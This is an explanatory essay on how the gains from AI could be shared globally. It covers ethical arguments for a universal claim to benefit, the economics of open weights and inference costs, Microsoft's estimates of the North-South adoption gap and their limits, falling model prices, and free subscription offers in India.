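# How the benefits of AI could reach everyone: markets, open publication, public provision and global action

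## What does it mean for everyone to benefit from AI, and what are the options?

AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to bring the gains from artificial intelligence (AI) to people and countries that would otherwise get them late or not at all. It raises ethical questions, such as what the makers of a technology owe to everybody else, if anything, and questions of economics and policy, such as which institutions could deliver the benefits and who would pay. It matters most if AI turns out to be transformative, meaning able to change economies and daily life as deeply as electricity or the steam engine did. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that a few high-income countries and China do most AI development, while about a third of the world's people have no reliable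 internet connection.

"Benefit" can mean at least three things, which people often confuse. People may have access to AI, meaning that they can use a system in practice, given its price and the local internet connection, language and law. They may be better off for using it. Or they may receive a share of the income it generates. Access does not guarantee that people will be better off, and neither brings them a share of the income.

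### The claim that everyone is owed a benefit

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) approaches the ethical question through two inventions. One is obstetric forceps, which grip a baby's head and help it out in a difficult birth. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed them in the early 1600s. The alternatives at the time were breaking the mother's pubic bone, a dangerous late termination, or a caesarean section, which was often fatal. To protect its business, the family hid the forceps in medical bags and under surgical drapes for more than three generations. In 1723 a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, publicly demonstrated a similar device of his own. According to the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps*, forceps were common knowledge by the 1730s but took time to come into extensive use.

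The other invention is the three-point seat belt, which holds both the hips and the chest. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed it in the late 1950s, and Volvo let every other car maker use the patent without paying royalties. Volvo says it did so immediately (Volvo Cars, *3-point safety belt from Volvo*), while Lemelson-MIT's short biography, *Nils Bohlin*, dates the decision to around 1963. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for the US road safety agency, credits seat belts with saving 329,715 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. That figure includes lives saved by plain lap belts as well as by Bohlin's design.

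The contrast between secrecy and a gift is fair, but the Chamberlens were willing to sell. Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 hoping to find a buyer, as Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past*, but his trial delivery failed and the patient died. A petition to the House of Commons, found among papers at the family's old house in Essex, suggested that Chamberlen would disclose his method if the House granted him a sum of money. Gooch describes it in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*. A public buyer could therefore have paid the inventors and published the design, but none did. The two inventors' positions also differed, because Volvo made its living from cars and could afford to give away a belt, whereas the Chamberlens relied on the forceps to set them apart from their competitors.

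From these cases Gabriel and Kasirzadeh move to what they call the Central Claim, that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. "Everyone" includes people who contributed nothing directly to the invention. "Materially" means that people get goods or services they can actually enjoy, so a theoretical opportunity, such as a free website for someone without an internet connection, does not count. The benefit may come directly, through an intermediary such as a government, or as money. The claim covers only technologies that are both transformational and hugely valuable, so it might not apply to AI if AI turns out not to be both. It is separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed.

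Five arguments support the claim:

- Human rights: people have basic rights to such things as nutrition, health and education, and where a technology is necessary for these, or is the best feasible way to provide them, they have a claim to it.
- Global benefit: those who can do something extraordinarily good at little or minor cost to themselves ought to do it.
- Circumstances of birth: it is unfair that the place where people are born, which nobody chooses, does so much to decide how their lives go, and technology is a powerful means of evening out those chances.
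- The tree of knowledge: AI developers draw on knowledge that generations accumulated, and on the present work, data and taxes of people around the world, and they owe something in return.
- Global economic institutions: the rules of the world economy bind everyone and leave many people deprived, so those who gain from the system, or have the power to correct its effects, share a duty to do so.

All of these arguments are open to objection. The human rights argument stops applying once people's basic needs are met, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most ordinary uses of AI are probably not yet necessary for human rights. The global benefit argument depends on a "minor cost", which sounds odd for a technology that takes enormous sums to build, but they reply that the cost should be judged relative to the gain. Many people who agree that the lottery of birth is unfair deny that anyone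 else has a duty to correct it. The tree of knowledge argument faces an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people who passively enjoy a public good do not normally owe payment for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers are not passive, since they process public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell the result.

The tree of knowledge argument applies less clearly to young children or the inhabitants of remote islands, who seem to have contributed little. The reply is that nobody can trace individual contributions, so the best practical course is to see that everyone gains. That looks more like an argument from convenience than proof that everyone is entitled to a share. However, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rest their case on the overlap among the five arguments rather than on any single one, and describe the result as a claim that holds unless something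 weightier overrides it.

The most serious objection is that inventors, who put in the effort, skill and money, earn a special right to the returns, including the right to keep the invention to themselves. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights lends this some support, because the article that gives everyone a share in scientific advancement also protects the material interests of authors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept a good part of the objection. They say that inventors may deserve more than others, and that a fair return also keeps invention going. But they reject a right to exclusive benefit, because everyone can be owed something significant even if some people are owed more.

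The reply works against the Chamberlens but is less decisive against an ordinary technology company, which usually wants to sell its product at a price it chooses rather than keep it from the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that ordinary sales can satisfy the Central Claim, provided that prices do not unduly limit who uses the product. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much, how soon and at what price, and institutions settle those questions rather than the five arguments.

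### The options

For transformative technologies such as advanced AI, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect a mixture of open publication of research and models, commercial services that are free at the point of use, state provision, and joint action by many countries.

A developer trains an AI model by processing very large amounts of data on specialised chips. These chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Running it to answer requests is called inference, and every request uses compute. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers that it controls or authorises, and people use the model through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends it requests, usually for a fee per use). With an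 open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, though the developer may keep the training data and code secret.

Open publication means putting research papers or model weights where anyone can download them. A service is free at the point of use when the user pays nothing when using it, because a company, an advertiser or a taxpayer pays. Public provision means a government buys access for its citizens, builds models, or uses AI in schools, clinics and offices. Global action means several countries, usually with international bodies or companies, pay for or organise something together.

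Dennis and colleagues cut the subject differently, by asking what changes hands:

- Development resources: compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. These help a country to build systems that suit its own needs. But one resource is of limited use without the others, and spreading them may help malicious actors too.
- Access to finished systems, through apps, APIs or downloadable weights. Recipients avoid the cost of developing a model, though they still need devices, electricity and connections, and wide access to powerful systems carries its own risk of misuse.
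- Financial proceeds: part of the profits or tax revenue that AI generates. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, but companies have legal duties to their shareholders, and no settled machinery exists for paying people across the world.

In a summary of the same work, also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest that sharing access might be relatively tractable and that a comprehensive scheme would need elements of several approaches.

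Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list the channels through which benefits reach people, while Dennis and colleagues list what reaches them. The two lists can therefore be combined into a grid, with typical examples in the cells.

| Channel | Development resources | Access to systems | Financial proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Research papers, training methods, open datasets | Downloadable weights | None directly |
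| Free commercial services | Little, apart from free cloud computing for some developers | Apps with a free version | None, unless a company gives away part of its profits |
| Public provision | National supercomputers, training for engineers | Subsidised use, AI in public services | Taxes on AI profits, spent at home or as foreign aid |
| Global action | Shared pools of compute | International subsidies, as donors already provide for vaccines | A global fund |

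The upper half of the right-hand column is nearly empty. Open publication and free commercial services can give a great many people access to AI, but they don't pay them anything. Only governments, acting alone or together, have an established way to redistribute money, through taxation.

Most of this effort may also be unnecessary, a possibility that Dennis and colleagues take seriously. They note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using leading models through an API was falling quickly. If AI spreads this way by itself, deliberate sharing would add little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that markets have already brought consumer AI to many people, but they doubt that markets will be enough, because many places lack the infrastructure, companies have little incentive to design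 for customers who cannot pay much, and AI may itself produce new inequalities that no seller has a reason to correct.

### Why the choice of institution matters

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can shut people out at a reasonable cost. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives everyday examples of the four types that result. Food and smartphones are private goods, both rival and excludable. Fish stocks are common-pool goods because each catch leaves fewer fish and it is hard to keep boats away. Streaming services are club goods because an extra viewer takes nothing from the others and the company can lock out anyone who has not paid. Street lighting and knowledge are public goods, neither rival nor excludable.

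The parts of an AI system have different properties and fall into different categories. The weights are a computer file. Copying them costs next to nothing and leaves the original intact, so they are non-rival whether or not the developer publishes them. The developer chooses whether to exclude people from using them, much as the Chamberlens chose whether to share the design of the forceps. Weights that a company keeps on its own servers are something like a club good. Publishing them makes them a public good, and the company cannot later take them back.

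A chip that is busy with one person's inference request has less capacity for anyone else's. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares inference to electricity because every answer uses energy, network bandwidth and computing time, even though the knowledge in a model does not run out. This is one reason free services have limits. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 Google let developers make up to 50 free requests a day to its Gemini 1.5 Pro model through the API.

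The comparison with the seat belt is imperfect. Once a car maker had Bohlin's design, each belt took a modest amount of material and then served for years at no further cost, but a free copy of a model's weights requires paid computing for as long as people use it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models differ in this way from earlier open-source software (programs whose code anyone may use and change). Open models need substantial data and compute to train, adapt and deploy, and only a few actors can currently provide these, so the paper argues for public infrastructure alongside the free models.

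Some researchers treat this as a matter of degree. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) proposes an index that scores language models from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to non-rivalry (estimated from limits on API use and the number of users), non-excludability (licence terms, price and the quality of any free version) and the wider effects on society. But a single score can give similar marks to a freely downloadable model that few people can afford to run and a closed one with a generous free app, even though the two need quite different remedies.

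The two properties explain why no single option is enough. Charging any price for the weights turns away people who could have had a copy at almost no cost to anyone, but a developer that charges nothing must fund training some other way. Making inference free to users moves the cost to somebody else, who then has to decide how much to supply. Open publication can therefore make the weights free, but whoever runs the model must still pay for computing. A company can cover that cost for its users as long as it expects a return from subscriptions, advertising or future sales. A government can cover it from taxes and need not make a profit, but the governments with the poorest citizens also have the least tax revenue. That gap is the main economic case for several countries acting together.

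### What a country gains

A simple identity helps to keep access and benefit apart. The yearly gain that a country gets from using an AI system is:

population × share able to obtain the system × share of those who use it × average gain per user

"Able to obtain" takes in price, devices, connection, language and law. "Use" includes use through a go-between, as when a nurse consults the system on a patient's behalf. The gain is whatever the user gets, in extra earnings, better health or saved time, beyond what he or she pays for it. (For a product that people buy for themselves, economists call this the consumer surplus.)

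In a hypothetical example, two countries have 10 million people each, and a free offer doubles the share of people in both who can get the system.

| Invented case | Able to obtain | Use it, of those able | Gain per user | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, paid service | 40% | 50% | $200 | $400 million |
| Country A, free service | 80% | 50% | $200 | $800 million |
| Country B, paid service | 40% | 5% | $10 | $2 million |
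| Country B, free service | 80% | 5% | $10 | $4 million |
| Country B, free service, with training and local-language tools | 80% | 25% | $50 | $100 million |

The free offer doubles the gain in both countries, which adds $400 million in Country A but only $2 million, or 20 cents a person, in Country B. Whatever its price, the system does little for people who hardly use it and gain little when they do. Because the factors multiply, the gain from making the service free also depends on what has been done beforehand. If Country B had arranged the training and the local-language tools while the service still charged a fee, it would have gained $50 million, and making the service free would then have added another $50 million.

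Seat belts show that a technology can be widely available and still go unused. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies of all kinds saved 4,835 lives in the United States in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988. The main reason for the increase was that states had passed laws on wearing belts, and millions of people began to use belts that had been in their cars for years. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a short history by the German patent office (DPMA), describes a similar experience in Germany. New cars there had to have belts from 1974, and wearing them became compulsory in 1976, but only about 60% of people did so until a fine of 40 marks was introduced on August 1, 1984. The rate then rose above 90%. Making the patent free was clearly not enough on its own for everyone to benefit from the seat belt.

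The identity is true by definition, so it can't be used to make predictions. In practice, its factors affect one another. People who start using a system because it is free may use it less, or for less valuable things, than those who were already willing to pay, which would lower the average gain as access widens. The average also doesn't show whether a few people gain a lot while many gain nothing. If the country's own taxpayers fund the free service, the amount they pay has to be subtracted from the total. The total also leaves out losses to people harmed by others' use of AI, such as workers whose jobs it takes over.

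It also leaves out the owners' income. Suppose that each of the 2 million users of the paid service in Country A pays a foreign company $100 a year and still gains $200 after paying. The country gains $400 million, and $200 million goes abroad as the company's revenue. Country A could raise every factor in the identity and still own no part of the industry. A country with no users at all could, in principle, receive payments from a fund that holds shares in AI companies. Dennis and colleagues think it plausible that, by default, most of the financial proceeds will go to people in the few countries that dominate the industry. Schemes to divide that income differ from schemes to widen use.

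## How unevenly is AI used around the world?

Microsoft publishes the fullest figures on how many people use AI in each country. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code on request. In the second quarter of 2026, that share was 18.8% worldwide, according to a report on Microsoft's latest release by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). It was 28.8% in the Global North (roughly, richer countries) and 16.2% in the Global South (roughly, poorer countries). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 73.3%, while Thailand had 13.4%.

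These numbers are estimates with a good deal of modelling in them, and the modelling matters most for the poorest countries.

### How Microsoft counts users

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft estimates AI use in each country. Windows computers send diagnostic data to Microsoft unless their owners opt out. The company uses these data to calculate the share of its users who visited any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded computer use in a month, because they would pull the figure down. Where unusually few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, it mixes the local figure with the global average. If a country's rate of data sharing is half the world average, the two figures count equally in its estimate.

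Microsoft then uses the share of Windows users who use AI to estimate the share for the whole working-age population. It multiplies the Windows share by a factor for how many people have a desktop computer or tablet, uses each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic to estimate use on phones, and subtracts the people it has probably counted twice. In an invented country where 40% of Microsoft's users use AI and the computer factor is 0.5, the desktop share is 20%. If mobile traffic equals desktop traffic, the phone share is also 20%. The overlap is 20% of 20%, or 4%, so the final estimate is 36%.

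Microsoft calculates the computer factor by rescaling the number of devices per working-age person so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. Suppose those two countries have 0.01 and 0.9 devices per person. A country with 0.1 then gets a factor of 0.19, almost double the real number, while a country with 0.5 gets 0.6. Misra and colleagues set the minimum at 0.1 because estimates for the poorest countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. That may be reasonable, but it means that some of the reported use in those countries comes from the formula, and the true ratio of use between rich and poor countries could be larger than the published one.

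The step from computers to phones is also hard to check. It assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as their other time on the web. In places where most people go online only by phone, the minority who own a Windows computer are probably richer and better educated than everyone else, so scaling up from them may overstate use. The method could also understate use, because its list of 19 services leaves out the AI summaries that appear above search results, and it cannot count a patient whose nurse consults a chatbot.

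Microsoft has enough data to make separate estimates for only 111 of the 147 economies it covers. It gives the rest the average of a regional group. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger are all listed at 8.71% in the 2025 table, so the table can't show whether Nigerians use AI more than Malians do. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the series, also warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

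### Is the gap widening?

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports a widening digital divide, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports the same for the following quarter. The table also gives the figures for the second quarter and the ratio between North and South.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
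| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has grown by more than a quarter in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed because use rose by about a quarter in both groups over the period (26% in the North and 24% in the South). When two unequal numbers grow at the same rate, the difference between them grows too, so the wider gap is not by itself evidence that growth in the South is slowing.

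A steady ratio doesn't mean the South is catching up. If the ratio were still 1.78 when every working-age person in the North used AI, only 56% would use it in the South. The ratio will probably fall before then, because adoption of most technologies slows once nearly everybody has them, and the North would run out of new users first. But the North is still far from that point, with only 28.8% of working-age people using AI. In the latest quarter, adoption grew slightly faster in relative terms in the South (5.2%) than in the North (4.7%), a difference small enough to come from rounding.

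If AI use in the South keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach 22.9%, the North's level in early 2025, some time in 2028. That puts the South about three years behind, and the delay could lengthen if the North speeds up. Three years may not matter much for a chatbot that helps with homework, but it would matter more for a technology that changed who could compete in world markets.

Which countries seem to be doing well also depends on the measure. The ten countries that Microsoft lists as gaining the most percentage points in the second half of 2025 all have high incomes. Its list of countries where AI use has grown fastest since early 2025 is based on percentage growth, and it includes Mongolia, Laos and Kyrgyzstan. AI use in Laos grew by 31%, but from a base of 6%, so it rose by only about two percentage points. In France, it grew by 17% and rose by almost seven points.

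Most AI users already live in poorer countries, although a person there is much less likely to use AI than a person in a richer country. Microsoft's world figure of 18.8% is much closer to the South's 16.2% than to the North's 28.8%, so about four-fifths of working-age people must live in the South. That gives the South roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users.

The South in this sense must include China and India, which together largely determine its average. China's rate of AI use rose from 8% to 20% within months of DeepSeek launching its free chatbot in January 2025, and Misra and colleagues put the number of users there at more than 195 million. Elsewhere in the South, rates in the first half of 2025 ranged from 4.6% in Cambodia to 25.4% in Jordan. Japan's rate was 16.7%, although its income per person is more than seven times Jordan's.

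Jordan is an exception. Across all the countries, the rank correlation between income per person and AI use is 0.83, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The relationship flattens among the richest countries, most of which had usage rates between 25% and 45%.

### Light use, heavy use and paying

Microsoft's series counts someone who asked a chatbot one question in the period the same as someone who works with one all day. Measures based on traffic give more weight to heavy users and show the poorest countries much further behind. Low-income countries have somewhat less than a tenth of the world's people but, according to the World Bank, account for under 1% of ChatGPT use, so use per person there would be roughly a tenth of the world average. Microsoft estimates that in most of these countries between 5% and 9% of working-age people use AI, which is around half the world average.

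Both results could be true if the people who use AI in low-income countries use it rarely. Part of the difference may also come from the floor in Microsoft's formula, or from people choosing services other than ChatGPT. Traffic data have faults too. Misra and colleagues point out that the World Bank's ranking by ChatGPT traffic per internet user puts Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can swing the figure for a very small population. The ranking also leaves out the third of humanity without a reliable connection. The safest conclusion is that AI use in the poorest countries is well below the world average, though nobody has established by how much.

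Heavy use has also been growing much faster than the number of users. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, AI agents were involved in 83,000 merged pull requests (accepted changes to a program) in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft, which owns the site. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose from 15.1% to 17.8%. These figures are not broken down by country. If agents are used mainly in rich countries, which seems likely because most software companies are there, the gap between countries in how much work AI does is a good deal wider than the gap in how many people use it.

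Paying users are distributed differently from users as a whole. Microsoft reports that by late 2025 South Korea had more ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. Its rate of AI use at the time was 30.7%, or about 11 million people. India's rate in early 2025 was 14.2%, or roughly 140 million people. South Korea therefore had more subscribers than India with perhaps a twelfth as many AI users. India so far matters much less for funding AI than for how many people it reaches, so a company that looked only at its subscription income would have little reason to put Indian users first.

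### How much of the gap is about getting online?

Using a chatbot takes electricity, an internet connection and some ability to find and judge information on a screen. According to Microsoft, 98.1% of people in the Global North have electricity, 90.1% use the internet and 70.1% have basic digital skills. In the Global South, the figures are 88.9%, 65.7% and 48.2%.

Each step depends on the one before it, so the overall ratio of 1.79 for the first quarter of 2026 can be written as a product of factors, as in the identity for a country's gain.

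| Step | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Are online, of those with electricity | 91.8% | 73.9% | 1.24 |
| Have basic digital skills, of those online | 77.8% | 73.4% | 1.06 |
| Use AI, of those with digital skills | 39.2% | 32.0% | 1.23 |
| Use AI, of everyone | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

Differences in access to electricity and the internet account for a little over half of the ratio between the North's and the South's rates of AI use. Among people who are online, about 30.5% use AI in the North and 23.4% in the South, which narrows the gap from 12.1 points to about 7. If the South had the North's level of internet access and its new internet users took up AI as readily as the existing ones, its rate would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing slightly less than half of the gap.

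This arithmetic is rough. The internet figures are for 2024 and cover people of all ages, while the AI figures are for 2026 and leave out children and older people. Some people who lack "basic digital skills" by the official definition can surely use a chatbot. The electricity figures don't measure how often the power fails.

Misra and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that the main obstacle in countries with low internet use is access rather than demand. They looked at the 15 countries with the lowest internet use among those with their own estimates, where 27% to 61% of people were online. On average, 9% of working-age people in these countries used AI, compared with 17% in the wider set of countries. But among people with an internet connection, the figure was 23%, compared with 20% elsewhere. In Zambia it was 12% overall and 34% among those online, and in Pakistan it was 10%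 and 33%. Google searches for "ChatGPT", an independent source, also suggest unusually strong interest in Pakistan and Nepal.

The two calculations differ partly because they compare different groups. *Measuring AI Diffusion* compares the least connected countries with all others, including middle-income ones such as Indonesia, where only 16% of people online used AI. It also appears to count every country equally, so Gambia counts as much as Pakistan. The comparison of North and South gives most weight to China and India because of their huge populations. In early 2025, only 17% of internet users in China and 20% in India used AI.

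A bigger problem with reading the result as a forecast is that where only 30% of people are online, they tend to be the city-dwellers, students and better paid, who would be the first to try AI anywhere. The next 30% will be poorer and have less schooling. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend spending on digital literacy as well as connections. A fairer test would compare people of similar age, education and work in rich and poor countries, but telemetry does not allow this.

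Some of the figures for people online are also clearly artificial. The table gives 55% for Burundi and 51% for Chad, both higher than France. These figures come from dividing a regional average for AI use by each country's own, very low, rate of internet access, so they don't measure AI use among Burundians or Chadians.

In the very poorest countries, though, people first need internet access. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to International Telecommunication Union figures that the same paper cites. Even if all of them used AI, the share of the population using it would be lower than it is in the North today. Cheaper or better AI services cannot raise use above that limit unless people reach them through somebody else who is connected.

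The last factor in the table, 1.23, covers everything that keeps people with a connection and some skills from using AI. Price and the quality of the service in local languages are likely reasons. The kind of work people do must matter too, since a market trader has fewer uses for a text generator than an accountant. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions, which limit what a firm or public office can do with the AI it has.

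AI use also varies among rich countries, for reasons that have little to do with internet infrastructure. In late 2025, 64.0% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States. Microsoft links this gap to trust, citing a survey in which about 67% of people in the Emirates said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. It also credits the Emirati government, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and was using the technology in public services years before ChatGPT. These explanations are plausible, but it is hard to separate the effects of trust and government policy from those of the country's wealth, small size and large population of foreign professionals.

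### Where the industry is

AI companies are based in far fewer places than their users. As a rough guide, ten of the 19 services on Microsoft's list belong to American organisations, four to Chinese companies and three to Russian ones, while France and South Korea have one each. None comes from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. Microsoft chose which services to look for and may have missed local ones, but a service with a large share of any national market would have been hard to overlook.

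The United States leads the world in frontier models (the most capable at any given time) and in the data centres and chips that run them, but it ranked only 24th for AI use in late 2025 and 21st in early 2026. Singapore, in second place, has no service on the list. So people in a country can use AI widely without a domestic AI industry, at least while foreign companies are willing and allowed to serve them.

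DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China in 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. In all four countries, American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimates that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. It attributes this to the chatbot being free, with no credit card needed, and to partnerships with companies such as Huawei, which helped build DeepSeek into African telecom services.

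## How far do markets and free commercial services reach?

DeepSeek spread in Africa largely because it was free and needed no credit card. People who think markets alone will bring AI to everyone expect much more of this. Once a company has trained a model, serving one more user costs it little, and prices are falling fast. Poor countries have growing populations and rising incomes, so companies have a reason to win customers there early. Dennis and colleagues add that software tends to spread more easily than physical technologies.

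ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). Its maker, OpenAI, gave a total of 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The two totals can't be added, because many people use both apps and a monthly count includes people who open the app only once.

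Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of working-age people use AI, or roughly a billion people, which is fewer than OpenAI alone counts. OpenAI's figure may include children, pensioners and people with more than one account. But Microsoft's method, which starts from Windows computers, may also miss people who have only a phone. If so, commercial services reach further than Microsoft's estimate suggests.

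### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, has been falling about 13-fold a year as cheaper models catch up. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

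In an earlier study, Epoch AI applied the same idea to the prices that companies charge per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It set thresholds on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score, and looked for the cheapest model that had reached each one by a given date. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher on a test of general knowledge and cost $0.18 per million tokens. Across all the thresholds, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though the fastest falls were recent and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

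Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. It cites work by Erol and colleagues that found a 24.5-fold fall on one set of mathematics problems but only a 3.2-fold fall on another. The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even if each token is cheap.

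Any of these rates would shorten the wait for people with little money. Suppose someone can afford a twentieth of what an American pays. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that person can buy today's American service in ln 20 / ln 13 years, or about 14 months. At 5-fold a year, the wait is about 22 months. If price were the only barrier, poor users would be one or two years behind, and Americans would have moved on to something better by the time poor users could afford today's service.

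In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model through an API (a million tokens in and a million out) cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the same use would cost about 11 cents a month after two years, or 0.1% of average monthly income in Ethiopia. This assumes that the user still wants the early-2025 model. It also leaves out the cost of a phone and a data plan, which does not fall 13-fold a year.

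### Who pays for a free service

At four hundredths of a cent a question, serving someone who asks ten questions a day costs about $1.46 a year. At the January 2025 price, it would have cost $1,095. A company can afford to give the service away at the lower price, but serving hundreds of millions of such users would still cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which the company would have to fund some other way.

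Part of the money for free use comes from subscribers. In an invented example, 5 of every 100 users pay $20 a month and each costs $8 to serve. The $60 surplus lets the company spend 63 cents a month on each of the other 95. In a poorer country, perhaps 2 in 100 pay $5 and cost $2 each, leaving 6 cents a month for each free user. That would buy about 150 questions at the price above, but very little work by an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself). If free users in the poorer country get the same service as those in the richer one, subscribers elsewhere or investors are paying for it.

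Advertising is another source of revenue. Companies also benefit from free users' conversations, which can help them improve their models. Phone companies bundle AI subscriptions with their data plans to attract and keep customers, and the AI company reaches millions of people it would otherwise have to find one by one. With promotional offers, the company takes a loss now in the hope that people will pay later. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading AI companies may already be doing this everywhere, charging less than their services cost to provide, in order to build a large base of users.

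In 2025, three AI companies offered free subscriptions to their paid plans in India. In July, the AI search company Perplexity offered a free year of its Pro plan, normally about $200, to all 360 million customers of Airtel, the country's second-largest mobile operator. In October, Google offered 18 free months of its AI Pro plan to subscribers of the rival network Jio, an offer worth ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month (Bordoloi, 2025, *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*). On November 4, OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, a plan between the free version and the more expensive ones. It renews at ₹399 a month (between $4 and $5) unless the user cancels (Business Today, 2026, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*).

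| Offer in India | Open to | Starting | Free for | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro | Airtel customers | July 2025 | 12 months | About $200 a year |
| Google AI Pro | Jio subscribers | Announced October 2025 | 18 months | About ₹1,950 a month |
| ChatGPT Go | Users in India | November 4, 2025 | 12 months | ₹399 a month |

These offers are less generous than they look. Perplexity's was worth $72 billion at the list price of $200 per customer, but it cost the company money only when customers signed up and used the service. Most of those who ignored the offer would never have paid $200 for a search tool.

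The first evidence of what happens when a free period ends comes from the oldest offer, Perplexity's to Airtel users. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (August 2026) reported that downloads in India had fallen sharply, while use was holding up and revenue was rising. The fall in downloads means little, since people download an app once and can then use it for years. The rise in revenue is harder to interpret because Perplexity's revenue was so low before the offer. In the second quarter of 2025, just before it began, Perplexity took only $8 million worldwide from in-app purchases, according to Sensor Tower figures in BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*. A small minority of the Airtel users could have produced a clear increase by paying, even if everyone else went back to the free version.

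It is too early to know how many people will keep ChatGPT Go. The first free years ended on November 4, 2026, and Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) explains how users can find out when their own free year ends. Some who try to cancel are reportedly offered three months at ₹99 a month, a quarter of the usual price. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the discount may appear after they complete a survey, give price as their reason and name Gemini as the alternative. Competition helps these users for now, but OpenAI will have less reason to discount once the Jio offer starts to run out around the end of April 2027.

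OpenAI began showing ads in India in August 2026, while the free year was still running. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports that logged-in adults on the free version and ChatGPT Go see labelled ads below the answers, while the more expensive plans have none. Gupta (2026), in an article with the same title, adds that advertisers cannot see users' chats and that OpenAI keeps ads away from health, mental health and politics. That is a sensible protection, but it means that a question about a sick child earns no ad revenue, so revenue from other questions, such as those about shopping, has to cover the cost of answering it. Ads are probably worth less in poor countries too, because advertisers pay to reach people who can buy things.

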